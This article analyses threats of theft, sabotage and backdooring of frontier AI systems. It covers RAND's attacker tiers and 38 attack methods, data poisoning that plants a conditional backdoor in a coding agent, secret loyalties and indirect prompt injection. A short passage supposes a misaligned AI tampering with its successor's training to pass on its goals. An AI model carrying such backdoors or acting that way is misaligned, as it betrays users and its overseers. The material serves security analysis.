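# Sabotage of and unauthorised access to advanced AI as a route to catastrophe

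## What can be attacked, and the argument in outline

Sabotage of and unauthorised access to advanced AI is a threat scenario in AI safety and security in which a hostile state, a criminal group or an insider (someone who misuses legitimate access) steals, takes over, damages or secretly alters a highly capable AI system, and severe harm follows. Unauthorised access means using, copying or altering a system without being entitled to do so. Sabotage means damaging or altering a system or its development with hostile intent.

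Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, illustrate the scenario with a hypothetical attack in late 2028, when AI agents write roughly 95 per cent of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company, gain lasting access to its internal systems and learn how it screens its training data. They then flood public code repositories with material designed to pass the screening. The company's next coding agent is trained on this material and begins to insert subtle security flaws into software. It does so only when it appears to be working in an American setting, and rarely enough that the flaws pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the software, and the officers use the flaws to enter financial, military and industrial control systems. The company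 takes nine months to discover the attack. Because nobody can tell which code is safe, government and industry have to rewrite years of it.

The agent in this story does a skilled engineer's work in one field, which falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, discusses a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, uses "frontier model" for a model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones at the time of its development, so one year's frontier model may be unremarkable the next. The 2028 agent is a frontier model, and the story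 does not depend on a more capable system.

Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" to mean incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and they leave society to decide the exact threshold. Harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, fall below it. The permanent destruction of humanity is far above it, and the 2028 story is somewhere in between.

### Where an attacker can reach a model

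The core of a trained model is its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers produce the weights in stages, and an attacker's opportunities differ considerably between stages.

In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from text and code, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from public sources. Anyone who can publish on the open internet can therefore try to influence this stage without breaking into anything. But an outsider cannot control whether planted material survives the developer's filters, ends up in the training set or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. This explains the burglary in their story. The officers could have written to public repositories from anywhere, but they needed inside access to learn what the filters let through.

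Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour using smaller sets of example answers and human judgements of its outputs. Most of this data is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider or an insider's credentials. The exceptions include data that developers buy from outside suppliers and ratings that users give. Banerjee and Aarne judge, though they have not measured this, that companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect hostile material from the internet and underestimate the threat from their own staff.

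The finished weights are stored as files, which RAND says run to terabytes for frontier models. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But after a successful copy, the thief needs little more than the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. An attacker who can write to the storage could instead replace the genuine weights with a doctored version. Developers can catch this by checking the file's digital fingerprint against a trusted record. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also identifies the software supply chain as an opening, since the program code and add-on components distributed with a model can be tampered with.

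Developers also use models internally, sometimes before any outside customer does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists insider threats among the dangers of internal use, because an internal model increases the damage a malicious employee can do and is itself a high-value target for theft or sabotage. For example, an employee might use an advanced internal model to develop bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks, without first having to get into the company as an outsider would.

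Anyone with an account can use a publicly deployed model, but they see only prompts and answers, and are subject to any refusals and monitoring the developer has set up. Many deployed models now also read web pages and e-mail, write files and run programs, so an attacker can hide instructions in material the model will later read, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless when given to an isolated chatbot and dangerous when given to an agent with permission to change a database. Staff who run the service can also access logs, model versions and deployment settings.

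Attackers can also target the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which don't belong to any single stage and exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, find them far harder to contain than weights, because a casual remark can reveal a useful idea to outsiders.

### What an attack breaks

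Information security traditionally protects three properties. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Integrity means data and systems stay authentic and free of tampering. Availability means a system works when its owners need it. Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example of how each can be violated: the theft of weights, a backdoor in a frontier model, and an attack that knocks a data centre offline. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present.

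Attacks on AI systems take four broad forms, and they line up with the three properties only roughly.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Copies the weights or the know-how behind them | Confidentiality |
| Use in place | Puts the model to work without copying or changing it | No clean match |
| Degradation | Makes the model less capable, slower or less reliable | Integrity, or availability if the attacker disables the machines |
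| Subversion | Alters the model so that it serves the attacker | Integrity |

Use in place fits badly because all three properties can appear intact. Nobody has taken or changed the weights, and the service runs normally, yet the model is helping someone it should refuse. Natanzi and Tang add further objectives to the traditional list, and two of them fit better. Safety includes preventing dangerous help and evasion of the rules. "Agency control" means that a model acting in the world stays within its user's intent, its permissions and the organisation's policy.

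Sabotage takes two forms, degradation and subversion. (Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for degradation alone.) Degradation makes a model less capable, which tends to show on routine performance tests. Subversion varies more widely. The crudest example is a uniform political slant, which testers can expose by repeatedly asking the model political questions. A backdoored model is harder to detect because it can behave perfectly until it meets its trigger. The most sophisticated example is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed and deliberately trained disposition to advance one actor's interests, which would need no trigger. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (Evan Hubinger, 2024) uses "sabotage" in a different sense, for harm that a misaligned AI does on its own initiative, whereas the attacker in the present scenario is a person or a state.

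Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives protect availability, because outages cost money, and that confidentiality is getting more attention but integrity gets too little. Their point about availability holds for everyday failures and ordinary cybercrime. It is less convincing for a state that wants to wreck a rival's data centre, because a company's lost revenue is a poor guide to what such a state would spend on an attack.

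A single break-in can serve several of these ends. The officers in the 2028 story first read the company's secret filtering methods, a breach of confidentiality, then used what they learned to corrupt the next model, a breach of integrity. When the company discovered the corruption, its customers lost a tool they depended on for nearly all their programming, a loss of availability. Depending on what the stolen credentials opened, the officers might also have been able to copy weights or run unreleased models. Natanzi and Tang describe a similar progression, in which an attacker starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an AI agent to read it and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access. Evidence of one purpose therefore does not rule out the others, so a company that catches an intruder copying files still has to check whether the intruder changed any.

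### How the worry took shape

Early discussions treated poor security as something that makes other dangers worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into four categories, including malicious use, and noted how they can worsen one another. For example, a company racing its competitors might spend less on information security, and its system might then leak to someone with bad intentions.

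RAND's 2024 report treated the leak as a security problem with an explicit attacker. Its team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier companies, and ranked attackers in five tiers and protection in five levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct lines of attack in it. RAND deliberately looked only at theft, copying and mimicry of weights, because it judged that weights concentrate the whole cost of training in one asset and are more practical to guard than training data or architecture. It acknowledged that integrity and availability matter but did not cover them.

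Google DeepMind's April 2025 account considers theft alongside other risks from AI. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where a user deliberately has the AI cause harm against the developer's intent, from misalignment, where the AI itself knowingly acts against that intent. Theft belongs under misuse, because a thief with the weights escapes the monitoring and access restrictions that are meant to keep ordinary users from dangerous capabilities. Subversion is harder to classify because it begins with a hostile person, as misuse does, but once the tampering has worked, the model may act against its developer without further instruction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and leave gaps.

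Sabotage has also been proposed as a tool of statecraft. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, an essay on the same idea, describes methods ranging from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging AI infrastructure. On this view, sabotage is a way to avert catastrophe. Dan Braun (2025), by contrast, argued in *Implications of the AI security gap* that sabotage is sufficient to cause one. A company might prevent every theft of its AGI and still face disaster if an attacker tampered with the AGI or the controls around it. Braun, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offered this as a personal opinion and supported it with reasoning, not experiments.

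### The four premises

With the variants put aside, the scenario rests on four claims:

1. The system is valuable enough that someone will attack it.
2. Some attacker is able to succeed.
3. Success gives the attacker a dangerous capability, or releases one.
4. Nothing stops the harm in time.

The 2028 story meets all four conditions. The agent writes most of the important code, a well-funded intelligence service attacks it, the flaws give access to critical systems, and nobody notices for nine months. If the filters had caught the planted material, or if testers had found the flaws in the first week, the operation would have been expensive and embarrassing rather than catastrophic.

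Because the argument needs every claim, its probability is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × P(dangerous capability, given success) × P(no timely stop, given the capability)

If each of the four factors were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, the product would be 1/16, or about 6 per cent, so a chain of plausible steps can still be improbable as a whole. Repeated attempts raise the probability. Ten independent attempts with those odds would have a 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48 per cent, chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since they would face many of the same defences and target the same few models, so the probability on these made-up numbers would probably lie between the two figures.

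Each claim has doubters, including some people who take the scenario seriously. On value, Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to invest in degrading AI at current capability levels, without an urgent race to AGI and before AI becomes central to weapons. Braun expects adversaries to be more interested in stealing a model than in sabotaging it, though he thinks sabotage would be much easier. On dangerous capability, RAND notes that the case for guarding a model depends partly on whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere. Stealing a model adds little danger if anyone can download a similar one. On harm, defenders can still limit the damage after the attack. Shah and colleagues suggest, for example, using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a capable hacking system finds fewer vulnerabilities.

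The argument depends on different steps for different attacks. Someone who steals the weights also gets the model's capability, so most of the argument about theft is about whether anyone can get the weights out. If an attacker uses the model in place, the developer can still cut them off, so much depends on how soon it notices. Subversion depends on concealment, because the altered model has to pass its tests and then stay in service long enough to do harm. Degradation is the hardest attack to link to dangerous capability, because a model that has merely become worse at its job gives nobody new powers. A catastrophe would have to come through something else, such as a failure in systems that depend on the model, damage to the safeguards around it, or the rival state's response.

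## What a highly capable system is worth to an attacker

Whether anyone will attack an AI system, the first of the four premises, depends largely on what they stand to gain. For an attacker who cares only about money, the rule is simple. An attack pays when

p × V > C + E

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize, C is the cost of the operation and E is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the cost of the punishment). Suppose a stolen model would be worth 10 billion dollars to a criminal group, and the group has a 5 per cent chance of getting it. Then p × V is 500 million dollars, and a group that feared no punishment could justify spending up to that amount. If it also faced a 20 per cent chance of a punishment costing 1 billion dollars, the expected penalty would be 200 million and the ceiling would fall to 300 million.

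The ceiling doesn't predict what the group will spend. If a 50-million-dollar operation had a 4 per cent chance of success, its expected profit before penalties would be 350 million dollars, while the 500-million-dollar operation with a 5 per cent chance would only break even. A sensible thief would choose the cheaper one. Long odds are also a weak deterrent when the prize is large, since even a 2.5 per cent chance of success gives an expected gain of 250 million dollars before costs.

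The hard part is estimating V. A developer's market value is not a suitable estimate because it also reflects staff, customers and data centres, which someone who copies a file does not get.

The rule is a poor guide to what states will do, because much of what they want has no market price, such as reading an adversary's military communications or keeping up in a technology that might decide a war. The penalty is just as hard to value when it could include retaliation. States also care about their position relative to rivals, so a government might fund an attack that gains it nothing usable if the rival loses more than it does. Governments still weigh potential gains against losses, but outsiders can't make that calculation for them, and a model's modest commercial value is no evidence that a state will leave it alone.

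### Where the value comes from

The most obvious value to an attacker is the labour that the system can replace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In March 2026, the company's AI agents worked more total hours than its human staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. But agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the hours counted include this waiting, six agent hours contain little more than one hour of work.

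Few attackers need to steal a model to use it, because they can pay for access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly 85 dollars. At such prices, a thief who wanted ordinary office work or programming would save little by stealing the weights, and would have to find the computers to run them. Theft is worth more to someone who wants a model that isn't for sale, or who wants to do things for which the developer would close their account.

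An attacker could use a highly capable system for hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested how well a model could exploit security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarises the October 2026 result, the model produced working attacks for six releases of the browser at roughly 1,000 dollars each, a tiny sum for an intelligence service. A foothold gained this way in a ministry's network can also remain useful after better hacking models appear. However, the model tested was GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, so the result is evidence that AI is valuable for hacking but also that some of this value is available without theft.

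There is less evidence on other military uses. If AI becomes central to weapons, a stolen model could be valuable for what it reveals about an adversary's systems, even if the thief has no other use for it.

An attacker can also benefit by reducing a rival's lead, without gaining any capability. If a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor and sabotage sets it back three months, it loses most of its lead. The saboteur benefits without learning anything or needing any computers. This is why some theorists expect rival states to consider preventive attacks.

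### Automated AI research

The system is also valuable because it can speed up AI research. Unlike ordinary labour, this work produces a better AI system, which may in turn do better research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. In June 2026 the company said this had not happened and was not inevitable.

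In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how far it had automated its AI research and development. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, "collaborates", it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but no area had reached level 5.

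Anthropic's 26 per cent figure is self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype built from internal records, including Slack messages, and Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that its own models made the ratings. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which presents its list of more than sixty research tasks as a first attempt based partly on brainstorming. Even a perfectly accurate index would measure only how much of the work AI leads. If the remaining 74 per cent includes the decisions that determine whether a model succeeds, people could still be the bottleneck.

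METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. On METR's central estimates, AI use adds nearly ten months of progress at the old pace to each calendar year.

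In informal polls, employees reported much larger gains, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, given its sample size and framing. There, METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it fully. This matters for theft because a model can be worth stealing for its research ability long before it can work alone.

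Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He has an obvious interest in keeping them private, but his explanation suggests that the know-how behind the speed-up is worth stealing. To a competitor that already has a good model, it is perhaps worth more than Anthropic's model.

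Someone who stole a model would not necessarily gain the whole speed-up, which also depends on computing power and researchers. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform, and METR's interviewees said that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant. A stolen copy of Claude would therefore help a rival laboratory, which has its own researchers and data centres, much more than a criminal gang, whose best option might be to sell it to such a laboratory. Sabotage could benefit an attacker without a laboratory, because a model made secretly loyal to that attacker could pass the loyalty on to a successor it helps to build.

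### How quickly the value fades

A stolen model is worth only what it offers beyond the best alternative, and the free alternatives keep improving. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

To get this number, its researchers combined results from many tests into a single capability score. For each day, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the test results, which is a generous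 standard. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

AISI's July estimate for cyber tasks is similar. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

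The true gap may be wider. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores, making the gap look wider than it is. In October 2026 Epoch estimated a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, using the newer GLM-5.3.

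A thief who took a closed model just after a large jump in capability would probably keep his advantage for longer than the average lag between closed and open models suggests. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Chinese open model, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

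An attack can be worth far less if a free model soon matches the stolen one. Suppose a stolen model earns its thief 100 million dollars a month more than the best free model would, and a free equivalent appears after four months. If the thief needs one month to get the model running, the theft is worth 300 million dollars. At a 5 per cent chance of success, the thief could justify spending only 15 million, compared with 500 million in the earlier example. To be worth 10 billion over a full four months, the model would have to earn an extra 2.5 billion a month. The advantage would probably shrink gradually as better free models appeared, making the theft worth even less.

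An attacker gains little from taking a system just to remove its safeguards once an open equivalent exists. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that users strip the refusals out of downloaded models, and that searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for the term used for such models returned more than 8,000 results. Someone who mainly wants an AI that never refuses can already get one if they accept a somewhat less capable system.

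### When a few months are enough

Many criminals may not bother to steal a system that will soon be free. Theft makes more sense for an attacker who can use a short advantage to gain something lasting.

Hacking is the best-supported example. AISI treats the open-weight lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Someone who steals a new closed model doesn't have to wait. They can search for flaws while defenders are still repairing them, then keep whatever access they gain. In the Firefox test, the period useful to an attacker was even shorter, lasting from when a fix was published to when it was delivered.

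Once a free equivalent of a model is available, defenders can use it too. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. If the companies are right, an attacker has more reason to want the model early, because waiting for a free equivalent also helps defenders.

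Stealing an unreleased model gives a thief more time before others catch up. The published estimates of this lag compare models that outsiders can test, and Epoch points out that leading companies don't always release their most capable ones. If a company uses a model internally for three months before launch, someone who steals it on the first day gets those three months on top of the usual lag.

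The value of a few months' lead also depends on the speed of progress. A four-month lead contains eight months of progress at the old pace if research goes twice as fast as it used to, and more than three years if it goes ten times as fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict such acceleration, with automated research compressing many years of progress into months. Stealing the leading model would save a rival only a few months of work in a slower period, but in a period like this it could keep the rival in a race it would otherwise lose, provided it had the computers to use the model.

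### Whether a lead could be decisive

The highest estimates of a system's value assume that a lead in AI can become a decisive advantage, meaning enough military or economic power to impose terms on everyone else. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against this. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that building useful products and getting people to adopt them is slower than improving AI methods. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, with the slowest adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, a state that stole the world's best model would still have to reorganise its industry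 and armed forces to use it, and its rivals would catch up in the meantime.

The agents that spend most of their session time waiting for people fit this argument well, but it applies to some uses more than others. A ministry trying to automate its paperwork faces procurement rules, old databases and reluctant staff. A small hacking unit has far fewer such obstacles, and nobody has to certify its tools as safe. AI research is similar, because a company can change how its own researchers work without waiting for the rest of the economy. If METR's finding of a roughly doubled pace is right, there was a real effect inside a single organisation within about a year.

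Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading quickly, since professionals often start using it without waiting for their institutions. The two sides later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. This narrows the dispute considerably, and much of what remains is about when strong AGI will exist.

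Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the case for a decisive lead to a wide audience with his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that huge numbers of automated researchers would then compress a decade of progress in AI methods into a year or less. The resulting systems would transform weapons and military strategy. His precedent was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps two or three decades defeated a large Iraqi army with few losses. If AI could create a gap of that size within a year or two, a lead of months would matter enormously. He concluded that the leading American laboratories had to protect their weights and research secrets from China, since theft would erase the lead.

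A decade of progress in a year would be a tenfold acceleration. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was twofold, and the top of its range was threefold. The acceleration that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on had therefore not been demonstrated more than two years after he described it. This doesn't refute him, because his forecast concerned a later stage, with AI doing the research largely by itself. His military conclusion also requires a state to build and field weapons, and those steps are subject to the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

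A state that steals a model can at best match the original owner, who still has it. To gain the kind of lead Aschenbrenner had in mind, the state would also need more computing power, better researchers or a way to slow the owner down. On his argument, theft is valuable chiefly because it removes the owner's advantage.

Attackers will act on what they believe a system is worth, whichever side is right. A government that accepts Aschenbrenner's argument may pay for an attack that Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a waste of money. Developers can make Aschenbrenner's argument more convincing by announcing how much AI is speeding up their work, even if the announcements are accurate and serve the public.

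## Who could attack, and with what means

The second premise is that somebody has the means to attack a valuable system successfully. RAND (2024) ranks attacks in five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them.

| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
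| OC2 | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
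| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The tiers rank operations, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND says the leading countries can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Few states could afford a single OC5 operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 400 to 800 million dollars of its military budget on cyber operations each year, and one OC5 operation at full cost would exceed that.

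OC4 and OC5 operations, the top two tiers, draw on state powers such as legal cover for staff and the ability to intercept communications networks, so a criminal group can't reach these tiers with money alone. States can also reuse what they build. If an agency spends 500,000 dollars developing a way into a popular browser and uses it in ten operations, the cost is 50,000 dollars per operation. RAND warns that estimates based on the full price of an attack therefore make states look more constrained than they are.

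### Thirty-eight methods and who could use them

RAND lists 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to a model's weights and sorts them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code on the company's machines, compromising the credentials of people with access, undermining the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the data. A fifth covers methods specific to AI, such as training an imitation of the model on its outputs. The other four are unusual ways of reaching data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical entry to buildings and equipment, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence operations, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired.

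Nearly all of these methods have been used outside AI. RAND included a method if it found a successful real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public. The tiers are therefore a useful measure of saboteurs too, but the list of methods covers only part of what a saboteur could do, because RAND was studying theft and left out data poisoning.

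RAND asked its experts to score how likely each tier of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point covers the next 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. RAND showed the experts draft scores, revised them after their comments, and held workshops where they could debate the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a rough consensus rather than a calculated average.

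Three of RAND's entries show how widely the methods differ:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff to gain access) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

Even an amateur has a reasonable chance of deceiving an employee. Bribery becomes realistic at OC3, where attackers have more money and time. A military takeover is unlikely to succeed even for the strongest states. Amateurs score above the minimum on 10 of the 38 methods, and OC5 attackers get the maximum score on 20.

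These figures are RAND's estimates of how likely a single method is to directly help an attacker advance towards the weights, not of how likely the attacker is to steal a model. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security. An operation that needs three such steps in a row, each with a 60 per cent chance, succeeds only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). But an attacker who fails with one method can often try another, and RAND expects states to have methods that its experts don't know about. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

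The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for these last two, the attackers who could do the most damage. The experts also agreed more about hacking than about bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers.

Attackers who want know-how instead of weights often need less capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in 2025, and the experts considered several routes feasible even for OC1 attackers. These included exposed credentials, badly configured systems and indiscreet former employees, which all depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning the use of people as sources.

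### Who would want to

Banerjee and Aarne profile four kinds of attacker who might corrupt an AI system: states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents. They rank states first. A state may want to weaken a rival's AI, gain an advantage on the battlefield or damage critical infrastructure. It has the staff and money for a long operation, and it may also have zero-days, which are software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about.

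States also have a record of technical sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. These cases show that states will sabotage technology they consider strategic, but are weaker evidence about corrupting an AI model, which is a different technical problem.

The main restraint on a state is the risk that the victim will identify it, which can damage its diplomatic relations or lead to sanctions or retaliation. A state also has a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to use them on a minor target, since each use risks revealing the flaw. Both restraints weaken as AI becomes more important, because a state will accept more risk for a target it values more.

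Terrorist groups might want to make a popular chatbot favour their cause or make an enemy's drones malfunction. Most have little money or skill, so they tend towards crude attacks such as planting text in public data. A foreign group that is caught risks a military response that could destroy it, and domestic terrorists face prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne consider terrorists moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed.

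Misaligned AI agents differ from other potential attackers because no person or state directs them. An AI system that had developed goals its developers didn't intend might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models probably couldn't do this but might soon be able to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, has since described recent autonomous cyberattacks as evidence that companies are failing to address misalignment. However, breaking into a network is a different task from secretly shaping a successor model.

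Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their main list. A criminal who can break into an AI company will usually make more money from ransomware or from stealing data or model weights than from altering a model. Their best counterexample is market manipulation. If investment firms relied on a model for trading advice, a criminal could bias it in favour of certain shares and buy them first. But the criminal couldn't predict how much the advice would move prices, would have to time the purchases correctly, and might attract the attention of regulators.

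Banerjee and Aarne's argument is convincing for criminals working on their own account. It is less convincing if a state pays a criminal group, because the group can then profit without finding a market for a corrupted model. It also applies less to crude disruption, since a gang might demand money to stop disabling a company's computers, much as ransomware gangs already do. It doesn't apply to theft, where Banerjee and Aarne accept that criminals have more to gain.

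### People who already have access

RAND places insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because protecting against either takes a similar investment, although insiders usually have far less money and expertise. An insider already has things an outside team might spend months trying to obtain, such as a working account and knowledge of which activity the company monitors. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one.

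Some insiders work for a foreign intelligence service, and others act from ideology or a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as only moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, partly because the threat of prison deters many people. The law is clearest when a foreign government is involved, because American law on economic espionage then applies. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

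In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a team that searches for surveillance equipment found the device on 30 September, about two days after prosecutors say he installed it. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he is charged with intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, and that the complaint alleges he planned to plant more devices. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*.

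These are allegations, and as of mid-October no court had ruled on them. The complaint does not explain what he intended to do with any recordings. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* notes that it was unclear whether he was acting alone, for another AI company or for a state. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

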